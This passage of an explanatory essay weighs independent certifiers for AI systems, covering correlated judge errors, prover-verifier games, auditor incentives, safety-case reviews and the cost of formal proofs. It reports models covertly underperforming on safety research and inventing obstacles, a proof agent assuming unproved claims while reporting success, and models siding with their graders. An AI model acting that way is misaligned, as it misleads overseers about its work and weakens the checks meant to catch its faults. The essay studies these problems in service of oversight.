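The argument therefore depends on both numbers being small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, which random parameters would almost never produce. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training gives no reward for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Both arguments are reasonable, but the paper does not measure either number in a real system. It also lists requirements for the rewritten training text but gives no finished method for producing it.

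The proof covers only hidden aims. It leaves out misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, groups of predictors that interact, and mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The last omission is serious for a certifier, because a certifier with no aims can still be wrong about the same things as the actor.

Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A LessWrong commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thinks such a system would probably form theories about itself, and that something equivalent to lasting goals could arise wherever its picture of the world is wrong. Bengio and colleagues' design keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder. The 2026 paper acknowledges that a network might contain beliefs that its stated explanations don't reveal, but argues that a hidden aim could do serious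 damage only through a sustained pattern of wrong risk estimates, and that training penalises wrong estimates.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that Scientist AI, if it succeeds, will run into the same alignment failures as AI agents. The worry is plausible because people could build an agent around a good predictor, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. Bengio told interviewer Robert Wiblin that the design is more compatible with agency than people had realised, and that earlier presentations could have explained this better. In the 2026 version, ordinary code that people can inspect would choose the actions, and the predictor would estimate the risk of each one.

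Predictions can also change what they predict. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on the bank. The 2025 paper suggested asking for the probability assuming nobody sees the answer, but people usually want a forecast so they can act on it. The 2026 version treats the release of an answer as another event whose effects the system has to predict, but still keeps those effects out of the training.

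LawZero now has much more money to test these ideas. It started with $40 million from philanthropic backers and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. Nobody can measure how often the guardrail's errors coincide with those of the models it monitors until it exists.

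Even a successful Scientist AI would be only part of a certifier. *AI Safety* (2026) describes it as a supervisory component that would work alongside independent verification and operational controls.

### Training a model to be checkable

A weaker judge might be enough if the actor learned to give answers that are easy to check. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues proposed *prover-verifier games* for this purpose. The verifier in these games is learned, so unlike a sound proof checker, it can accept an incorrect proof.

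Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried the idea on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems. A large language model wrote solutions, and a much smaller one estimated whether each solution was correct. The large model earned a high reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution when it played the "helpful" prover, and with a wrong solution when it played the "sneaky" prover. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions, using the known answers to label them as correct or wrong, and began another round.

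In one experiment, rewarding a model only for correct answers, as ordinary training does, made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those from a less heavily trained model.

Over the rounds of the game, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the game had trained it to convince only another model. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because it had learned to write more convincing mistakes. The helpful prover still ended up less accurate than a model trained only to be correct.

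This is good evidence that training can make a strong model's work easier for a weaker verifier to check, but the verifier may still accept wrong solutions. It learned to resist the ones that one prover had found, much as KataGo learned to resist particular attackers, and a different prover might find others. The researchers also had an answer key, which doesn't exist for good advice.

Later work reduced the need for an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier on written proofs that experts had graded, then trained a prover to earn high grades from the verifier. A verifier could predict the right grade while pointing to mistakes that weren't there, so DeepSeek trained another model to check its criticisms. The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the problems of the 2024 Putnam competition for university students. However, mathematicians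 nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct, while people agree much less about whether advice is good or an action is harmful.

### Separate programs that failed together

Adding a second judge seems an obvious way to catch the first one's mistakes. Software engineers similarly hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately and the programs voted, the others would usually outvote a program that made a mistake.

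John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested the assumption behind this plan in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

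Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

Several students had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different result after a computer rounds the numbers. Other students had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs, because some cases were harder than others, and keeping the students apart could not prevent that.

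A short formula shows how much shared failures matter. Suppose two judges each miss a fraction p of faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the judges always miss the same faults. Then

chance that both miss a fault = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two judges each miss 1% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01% of faults, or one in 10,000. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss a fraction of 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00307, or about 0.31%, which is about 31 times as many.

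| Correlation | Faults that both judges miss | Share of the first judge's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | none |

A second judge is still useful at a correlation of 0.3, since it cuts the misses by more than two thirds, but someone who assumed independence would expect a cut of 99%. The relative error in that estimate grows as the judges improve. If each judge misses only 0.1% of faults, both would miss one fault in a million under independence, but about 300 in a million at a correlation of 0.3.

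### Language models make similar mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found shared errors. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

The 60% counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the kind of correlation used in the formula, but it suggests that their mistakes often have a common source. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. A judge bought from another company may therefore be less independent than the buyer expects.

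Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. When the models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. A certifier with this bias would be most lenient towards the actors most like it.

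Both studies used models that are now old. A buyer can repeat the measurement on current models by giving the actor and the judge the same known faults and counting how many both miss. If the overlap is large, a different kind of check may help more than another language model. A bank, for example, could combine a model that judges its agent's advice with a fixed limit on payments and a later review of what happened to customers.

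The same reasoning applies to Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues suggest that one copy of it could guard another to add redundancy. But two identical copies would give the same answer to the same question, so the second could help only by answering a different question, such as whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm.

### When the actor trains on the verdict

A judge's error rate also depends on which outputs it evaluates. Suppose an actor produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are bad, and the judge misses 1% of the bad ones. Ten bad outputs get through. If the developer then trains the actor to produce outputs the judge approves, the training rewards those ten along with the good outputs, and the next version may produce more like them. If it does, the same judge will miss a larger share of the bad outputs.

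Wang and colleagues deliberately trained attackers against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. A developer who trains an actor on a fixed judge's verdicts could unintentionally train it to exploit the judge in the same way. Applying the Go result to language models is an inference, but recent evidence makes it more plausible.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training teaches a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, so it had to choose between them. The later versions sided more with the grader.

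The experiment can't show how often a released model would put its grader first, because the researchers had taught their models about the conflict and released models also go through safety training. It does show that reinforcement learning can push a model toward putting its grader first, and a certifier is a grader when its verdicts are used as rewards.

A developer can reduce the problem by keeping at least one judge out of both training and the choice among finished versions. Picking the version with the highest score favours any version whose faults the judge tends to miss. Bengio and colleagues set a similar rule for Scientist AI. Its developers may choose among versions only by how well each one fits a fixed set of data, never by what happened after people used it.

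A drawback of such a rule is that the held-back judge may detect faults the developer would like to correct. Once the developer trains the actor on the judge's verdicts, the judge is no longer independent and the developer needs a new one.

### When a model does the safety work

AI models now also help to build the tests and judges that certify other models. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (November 2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it invent obstacles and abandon solutions that worked.

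OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop tended to occur alongside ethical doubts about the task, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many cases. The researchers would then at least have known that the work was incomplete. OpenAI's monitors, which are a kind of certifier, mostly missed the behaviour.

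Such behaviour does most harm when people treat a failure to find faults as evidence of safety. Suppose a thorough search of a new system would find 16 faults, but the model doing the search reports only 10. The shorter list makes the system look safer, and its readers have no way of knowing about the other six.

The finding is a reason not to rely on the actor, or a closely related model, for all of the safety work. The earlier model did not have the problem, so not every model does. Because the matched tasks exposed a gap that the monitors had missed, developers could run a similar comparison on any model before trusting it with safety work.

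A model may also be able to tell when it is in training. LawZero researchers found that several language models could detect when someone had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish a type of disturbance that developers have used in training from one that developers sometimes use afterwards. The experiment did not show models behaving differently in the two situations. If a judge did behave differently, its good record in training would be weaker evidence about how it behaves later.

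### Who pays the certifier

A certifier with different weights and training data can still share the developer's reasons to approve a product. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes plans for governments to license private organisations that certify AI developers. The government would set the safety outcomes, and the certifiers would compete for clients. Supporters argue that private certifiers know the technology better than legislators and can keep their standards up to date.

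A Connecticut law creates a pilot scheme with up to five certifying organisations. Their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from liability. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers, which would also report to federal overseers. A bill to protect developers from some lawsuits failed in California.

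Under these plans, a developer would typically choose and pay its own certifier, so a strict certifier could lose business to a lenient one. There is good evidence from pollution auditing that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher.

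The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the source of the money may explain only part of the effect. Repeating the measurements would be harder with AI, because no instrument measures whether a model is safe.

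AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk would lose its own money, which gives it a reason to be strict. That reason is weaker for disasters that would cost more than the insurer could pay.

### What outside reviewers found

Many developers now support their decisions with a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need to be aware of its own situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do this, and tests suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the necessary abilities.

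Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument from outside in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe, to counter a developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is.

They found that the safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply a definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and the risk could differ greatly between the two.

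The reviewers also challenged the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the UK alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident involved stealth. The CrowdStrike example is strong because a single change got past ordinary controls and caused that much damage, but the Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

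Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on the tasks DeepMind had designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, partly because DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming deliberately. OpenAI's later findings on safety research make that concern harder to dismiss, although they involve a different model and a different kind of task.

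The review may be harsher than DeepMind's document deserves. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. They praised its clear structure and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field. They also had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the missing evidence may exist inside the company.

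The reviewers took account of errors that people can share. Each reviewer read the safety case alone and listed concerns before the group discussed them, so that one person's opinion would not shape everyone else's. The reviewers recommend the same practice to others.

Judging AI is still technically difficult when outsiders do the review. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that government bodies or accredited third parties validate safety cases. It also notes that evaluators often have no settled right answer to compare a system with, so they rely instead on expert agreement or on showing that the system is no worse than what people used before. Many companies also build products on a model that another company controls. If the supplier updates the model, the safety case may no longer apply to the product customers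 are using.

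## What separation costs and when it pays

A certifier that relies on proof has three main drawbacks. The prover uses computing time, people have to write and maintain whatever the proof depends on, and the system loses the benefit of safe actions that the certifier rejects. These drawbacks vary so much that certification can be well worthwhile for some actions but not others.

### Computing time

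Go shows that a proof can take much more computation than good play. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), a paper on another board game, notes that Go programs play far better than people, although nobody knows the result of perfect play. The standard board has 361 points, and the largest boards anyone has solved have about 30.

The work needed to solve Go grows very quickly with board size. The table shows results from van der Werf and Winands's *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*. Where a board needed two proofs, one that Black can win by a certain margin and one that Black can't do better, the figures include both.

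| Board | Points | Positions examined (with repeats) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 16 | 1.5 million | 2.8 seconds |
| 4×5 | 20 | 20 million | 30 seconds |
| 4×6 | 24 | 16 billion | 6.7 hours |
| 4×7 | 28 | 363 billion | 10.6 days |

They timed the 4×7 board on a different computer, but the number of positions doesn't depend on the machine's speed. Twelve extra points multiplied that count by about 240,000. Solving time also depends on more than size. The 5×5 board took just 14 minutes because Black wins the whole board, so one proof was enough.

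Better programs and hardware have improved speed more than the size of board that can be solved. In 2026 Kharma and Schintke's solver Sanko solved the 5×5 board in about a minute and a half on 192 threads, under a stricter repetition rule. The largest boards it solved also have 30 points, but they include the 3×10 board, for which the older program had proved only that Black wins by at least 6.

Hex has a similar gap. The slides *solving 10x10 hex*, by Pawlewicz and Hayward, list a run that took 63 days on 24 threads, or about four years on a single thread, to settle one opening move in the centre of the board. The first player can always win, but in 2020 nobody had a winning strategy for the original 11×11 board.

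Safety proofs do not always grow like this. The formula for a car's stopping distance covers every speed and distance at once, and proofs about software can cover all inputs with a general argument. Computation is likely to be the main burden only when nobody has found such an argument and the prover has to work through the cases.

### Twenty years of work, or 102 days

For software, people's time used to cost far more than computing time. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof, completed in 2009, at about 20 person-years. Designing and writing the kernel had taken 2.2 person-years.

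Nearly half of the 20 person-years went into general tools, and the developers expected a second kernel of this kind to take about six. The proof showed that the code does what its specification requires. Testing and early use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof then revealed another 144. Later proofs showed that one program can't change or read another's data without permission.

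The developers also had to keep the proof up to date. One change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on. New processors need new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on seL4's verification, announced in August that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were complete, more than two years after the correctness proof for the same processors. In June it had finished the correctness proof, on RISC-V processors, for a version of seL4 that can run critical and less critical tasks side by side, as a car's computer must.

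With AI, such work now takes much less effort. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how AI agents proved properties of xv6, a small operating system kernel that universities use for teaching.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, with two people directing AI agents |
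| Proof written | About 200,000 lines | About 1.27 million lines |
| Designed for verification | Yes | No |
| Runs on several processor cores | No | Yes |
| Proof that programs can't read each other's data without permission | Added later | No |

Even if both researchers worked every day, 102 days comes to about 0.6 person-years, roughly a thirty-fifth of the effort for seL4. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. The comparison is rough because the two projects proved different things. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware, as well as a file system and several ordinary programs, but it doesn't show that the kernel keeps programs' data secret from each other or that it ever finishes a task. The two researchers also designed the overall approach themselves and wrote 160,000 words of instructions to the agents.

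The effort saved on maintenance may matter even more. The researchers updated the proof 26 times to match new versions of xv6. In the 25 updates they could measure, the agents typically needed 35 minutes and two prompts, and the slowest update took about 12 hours.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a saving of similar size in a security software project. An encryption scheme that took a junior developer about six weeks required about six hours of supervision. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times and calls this single comparison illustrative. The scheme's proof rules out errors such as reading outside an array but doesn't show that the encryption is correct.

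People still had to check the trusted base. When the agent could not prove some claims, it told the prover to assume them and reported success, but a human reviewer noticed. In another program, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the formula, and the mistake showed up only when the program exchanged encrypted data with independent software.

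Checking the world model takes work too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 tests to compare their model of the computer with an emulator and two other RISC-V implementations, and found 35 discrepancies. For example, the model's disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The researchers corrected the model, and the agents had to repair the proofs that depended on it. Such repairs are easier when proofs take less work to produce, but someone still has to find the discrepancies.

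### Safe actions refused

How many safe actions a certifier refuses depends on the task and the prover, but proofs about seL4 give a rough idea of how often a weak prover fails to prove a true statement. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems that people had already proved. It proved 341 of them (51.67%).

If each theorem had been a claim that some action was safe, a certifier relying on this model would have refused almost half of the safe actions. This is only an analogy, because nobody chose the theorems to resemble an AI system's daily decisions. The failures can also have mundane causes. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), two reasoning models recognised that a theorem came from seL4 but misused a proof command specific to such work.

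Larger models can do much better, as the xv6 project shows. A better prover leads to fewer refusals without any change to the checker, so this problem should shrink as AI improves.

The need for a proof can also limit what a system does. Until June 2026, anyone who wanted seL4's guarantee against information leaks had to fix in advance how much processor time each group of programs would get, for as long as the system ran. A group that needed extra time to start up could not get a longer turn at first and a shorter one later. Proofcraft changed the kernel and its proof to allow several timetables.

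The xv6 researchers removed a keyboard shortcut that listed the running programs, because it read shared data without the usual protection against simultaneous changes. Students had used it to find bugs, so the verified kernel is slightly less useful to them. Verification can also delay speed improvements. At one point, verified seL4 took 227 processor cycles to pass a message between programs, while the fastest unverified version took 188.

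### A rule for deciding

Certifying an action is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the check plus the value of the safe actions it refuses. If the certifier stops every harmful action, the rule is

p × L > c + r × v

Here p is the chance that an action causes the loss L, c is the cost of one check, r is the share of safe actions the certifier refuses, and v is the value of an action. As an invented example, suppose p is 1 in 10,000, c is £2, r is 2%, and v is £500.

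| | If the loss is £1,000,000 | If the loss is £10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss prevented | £100 | £1 |
| Cost of the check | £2 | £2 |
| Value of refused actions | £10 | £10 |
| Net result per action | £88 gained | £11 lost |

The certifier breaks even at a loss of £120,000. Most of its cost comes from refusals, so a prover that refused fewer safe actions would help more than a cheaper one. If a person could review each refused action for £20 and approve the safe ones, the cost of refusals, averaged over all actions, would fall from £10 to 40p per action, and the break-even loss would fall to £24,000.

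The rule must also include the cost of writing the specification and world model. If that costs £500,000, a gain of £88 per action repays it after about 5,700 actions. A company that takes ten such actions a year would never recover the money, but a payment service might do so in a day.

Proof should also be compared with cheaper safeguards. Suppose a learned judge costs 10p per check, refuses 0.5% of safe actions and catches 90% of harmful ones. Its checks and mistaken refusals together cost £2.60 per action. If the possible loss is £1 million, the harmful actions it misses add £10 in expected loss, for a total of £12.60. The proof costs £12, only 60p less. If the possible loss is £10 million, the judge's total rises to £102.60, while the proof still costs £12. Proof therefore has its clearest advantage when the possible loss is very large, provided that its specification and world model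 cover the ways the loss could happen.

The hardest figure to estimate is often p. A system that fails once in 10,000 actions has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the certifier in the first column would prevent only £10 of expected loss and would no longer pay for itself. If an attacker could choose the action, p might be close to 1, and a check would be worthwhile even for small losses. The rule only works if the loss has a price, so for a disaster that no payment could make good, people have to decide what risk they will accept.

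### ARIA's change of course

ARIA, the agency behind the gatekeeper plan, had to decide whether one part of its certifier was worth funding. It had set aside £18 million for a single organisation to develop the machine learning, including AI that could build world models and find proofs. In June 2025 ARIA invited applications from non-profits that would be based in the UK and have world-class cybersecurity.

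ARIA announced in November that it had cancelled the grant. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Dalrymple now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, and that this made a dedicated team much less valuable. ARIA kept its work on mathematical tools and moved the £18 million to it.

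The decision separates a certifier's prover from its specification languages and proof-checking software. A specialised prover is useful only while it is ahead of general models, which may not be long. The languages and checking software don't become obsolete in the same way, because a better prover can use them too. ARIA also hopes that developers will train future models on these tools, because a proof checker is harder to trick than a set of tests.

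Events since then largely support ARIA's forecast about proofs. A general model wrote the proofs for xv6, and Philipp saw no change in quality after switching to another company's model partway through. But the cancelled grant was also meant to fund AI that builds world models, and success with software proofs doesn't show whether general models can do this well.

Under the revised plan that ARIA published in May 2026, the programme is now building open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write and check models, specifications and proofs. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using tools that help them find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall to protect connections to power grids and water systems. ARIA cancelled its planned second round of projects on physical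 systems, although it still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices later.

ARIA also thinks countries are now less likely to agree in time to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers. It says on its programme page that AI's rapid advance disproved its hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. The programme has therefore moved from containing powerful AI towards strengthening the systems that such AI might attack. This change is good evidence that one well-informed funder sees value in proof tools, but weaker evidence that anyone will soon put a certifier around a general-purpose AI system.

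### Making the actor easier to certify

The main alternative to a more powerful certifier is an actor that is easier to certify. The seL4 developers took this approach by first writing a prototype of their kernel in Haskell, a programming language that suits mathematical reasoning, and then rewriting it in C. The extra step doesn't seem to have added to the total work, judging by a standard formula for software effort, which predicted four person-years for a kernel of that size.

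Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe kernels whose designers went further, so that automated tools could verify them without anyone writing a proof by hand. Among other restrictions, these kernels can't be interrupted while handling a request and can't do several things at once.

An AI developer could similarly train an actor together with a certificate. One kind of certificate, a *Lyapunov function*, gives every state a number that falls at each step until the system reaches its goal. Suppose a heating controller halves the difference e between the actual and the desired temperature every minute. The square of the difference can serve as the function, because

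(e / 2)² = e² / 4, which is less than e² unless e is 0

This one line proves that the temperature approaches the target from any starting point. A neural network that controls a power grid has no such simple formula, but a second network can learn a suitable function. A verifier can then check that the function's value always falls. ARIA's revised plan includes support for these learned certificates.

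A developer could also turn a learned skill into ordinary code. Suppose a network has learned how fast a warehouse robot should drive near people. After studying its choices, engineers write a rule that caps the robot's speed in metres per second at 3 or half the distance in metres to the nearest person, whichever is lower. If the brakes slow the robot by 2 m/s every second, it needs v² / 4 metres to stop from speed v. At 4 m from a person, the rule allows 2 m/s and the robot needs 1 m to stop. Beyond 6 m, it drives at no more than 3 m/s and needs at most 2.25 m. A short proof shows that the robot can stop before reaching the person from any distance, as long as the person stands still and the brakes act at once.

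The rule leaves out some of what the network learned. The network may have learned to drive at full speed past a person behind a barrier, while the rule slows the robot to 1 m/s at a distance of 2 m. The robot still needs a learned system to recognise people and estimate their distance, because nobody can write that skill as a short rule. The proof then depends on that system's accuracy.

ARIA's gatekeeper plan combined the two approaches, since its boxed AI would have produced both narrower systems and their certificates. This design is most promising for jobs such as scheduling or controlling a machine, where people can state the goal exactly. It is harder to see how a general assistant could be built from such parts without losing most of its usefulness.

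The xv6 project suggests that designing for certification matters less than it used to for ordinary software. The researchers changed little in the kernel apart from fixing bugs, and the agents made the proof fit the code. But even small transformers remain hard to verify, so developers who want proofs about a neural network itself still need to design it with proof in mind.

### Why training still matters

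A certifier is more useful if the agent it checks has also learned to behave safely. If half of the agent's proposals are unsafe, even a perfect certifier will have to block them, and half of the agent's attempts will produce no result. Training can reduce that share, and it can also influence behaviour that no specification covers, such as whether the agent is honest.

People who write proofs with AI also benefit from a well-behaved prover. ARIA's plan doesn't require blind trust in its AI agents, but it says their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. With a more honest agent, for example, Philipp's project would not have needed a person to notice the added assumptions.

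Better training can also weaken the case for certifying a particular action. In the invented example, suppose training reduces the chance of a £1,000,000 loss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The certifier then prevents £10 of expected loss but costs £12, so it is no longer worthwhile. This calculation holds only for accidents, because KataGo's defeats showed that reliability in ordinary use does not protect a system against an attacker. A lower accident rate is therefore a poor reason to remove a certifier that guards against attacks.

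### Whether competition leaves room for it

A developer may decline to certify an action even when certification is worthwhile for society. Suppose the developer would pay only a tenth of the £1,000,000 loss and other people would bear the rest. Certification would cost the developer £12 and prevent £100 of expected loss, only £10 of which would be the developer's own. Skipping it would save the developer £2 per action but leave society £88 worse off. A competitor that skips certification can also charge less or release a product earlier.

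In the talk *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Trager (2025) argues that competition can erode the benefits of safety research. Competing developers balance safety against performance. If someone finds a way to make systems safer at every level of performance, developers may use part of the gain to move faster, for example by testing for less time. A certifier could have this effect if a company treated it as a reason to spend less on training or testing. Trager makes a theoretical argument and doesn't estimate how much of the benefit would be lost.

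Trager's remedy is for developers to verify that their competitors keep to similar standards. This is harder than verifying their own systems, because the competitor controls the system and decides what to reveal. Formal certificates could help, and ARIA is interested in methods that would let a company show that it has a valid proof without exposing confidential details. The developer checking the proof would still need evidence that it applies to the system in use.

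Competition can also encourage certification. Hospitals and electricity networks may refuse to buy an AI system without strong evidence that it is safe, in which case a certificate helps the developer sell to them. ARIA expects its tools to open up such markets. The incentive to certify is weaker for developers of consumer chatbots, because users can't easily judge a chatbot's safety and may prefer one that refuses fewer requests.

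Whether developers adopt separate certification will probably depend largely on how long it takes. A company racing its competitors can wait 35 minutes for AI agents to update a proof, but it is unlikely to delay a product for two years, the time between seL4's first and last main proofs on 64-bit Arm. Where certification remains that slow, developers will probably do it only if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer requires it.
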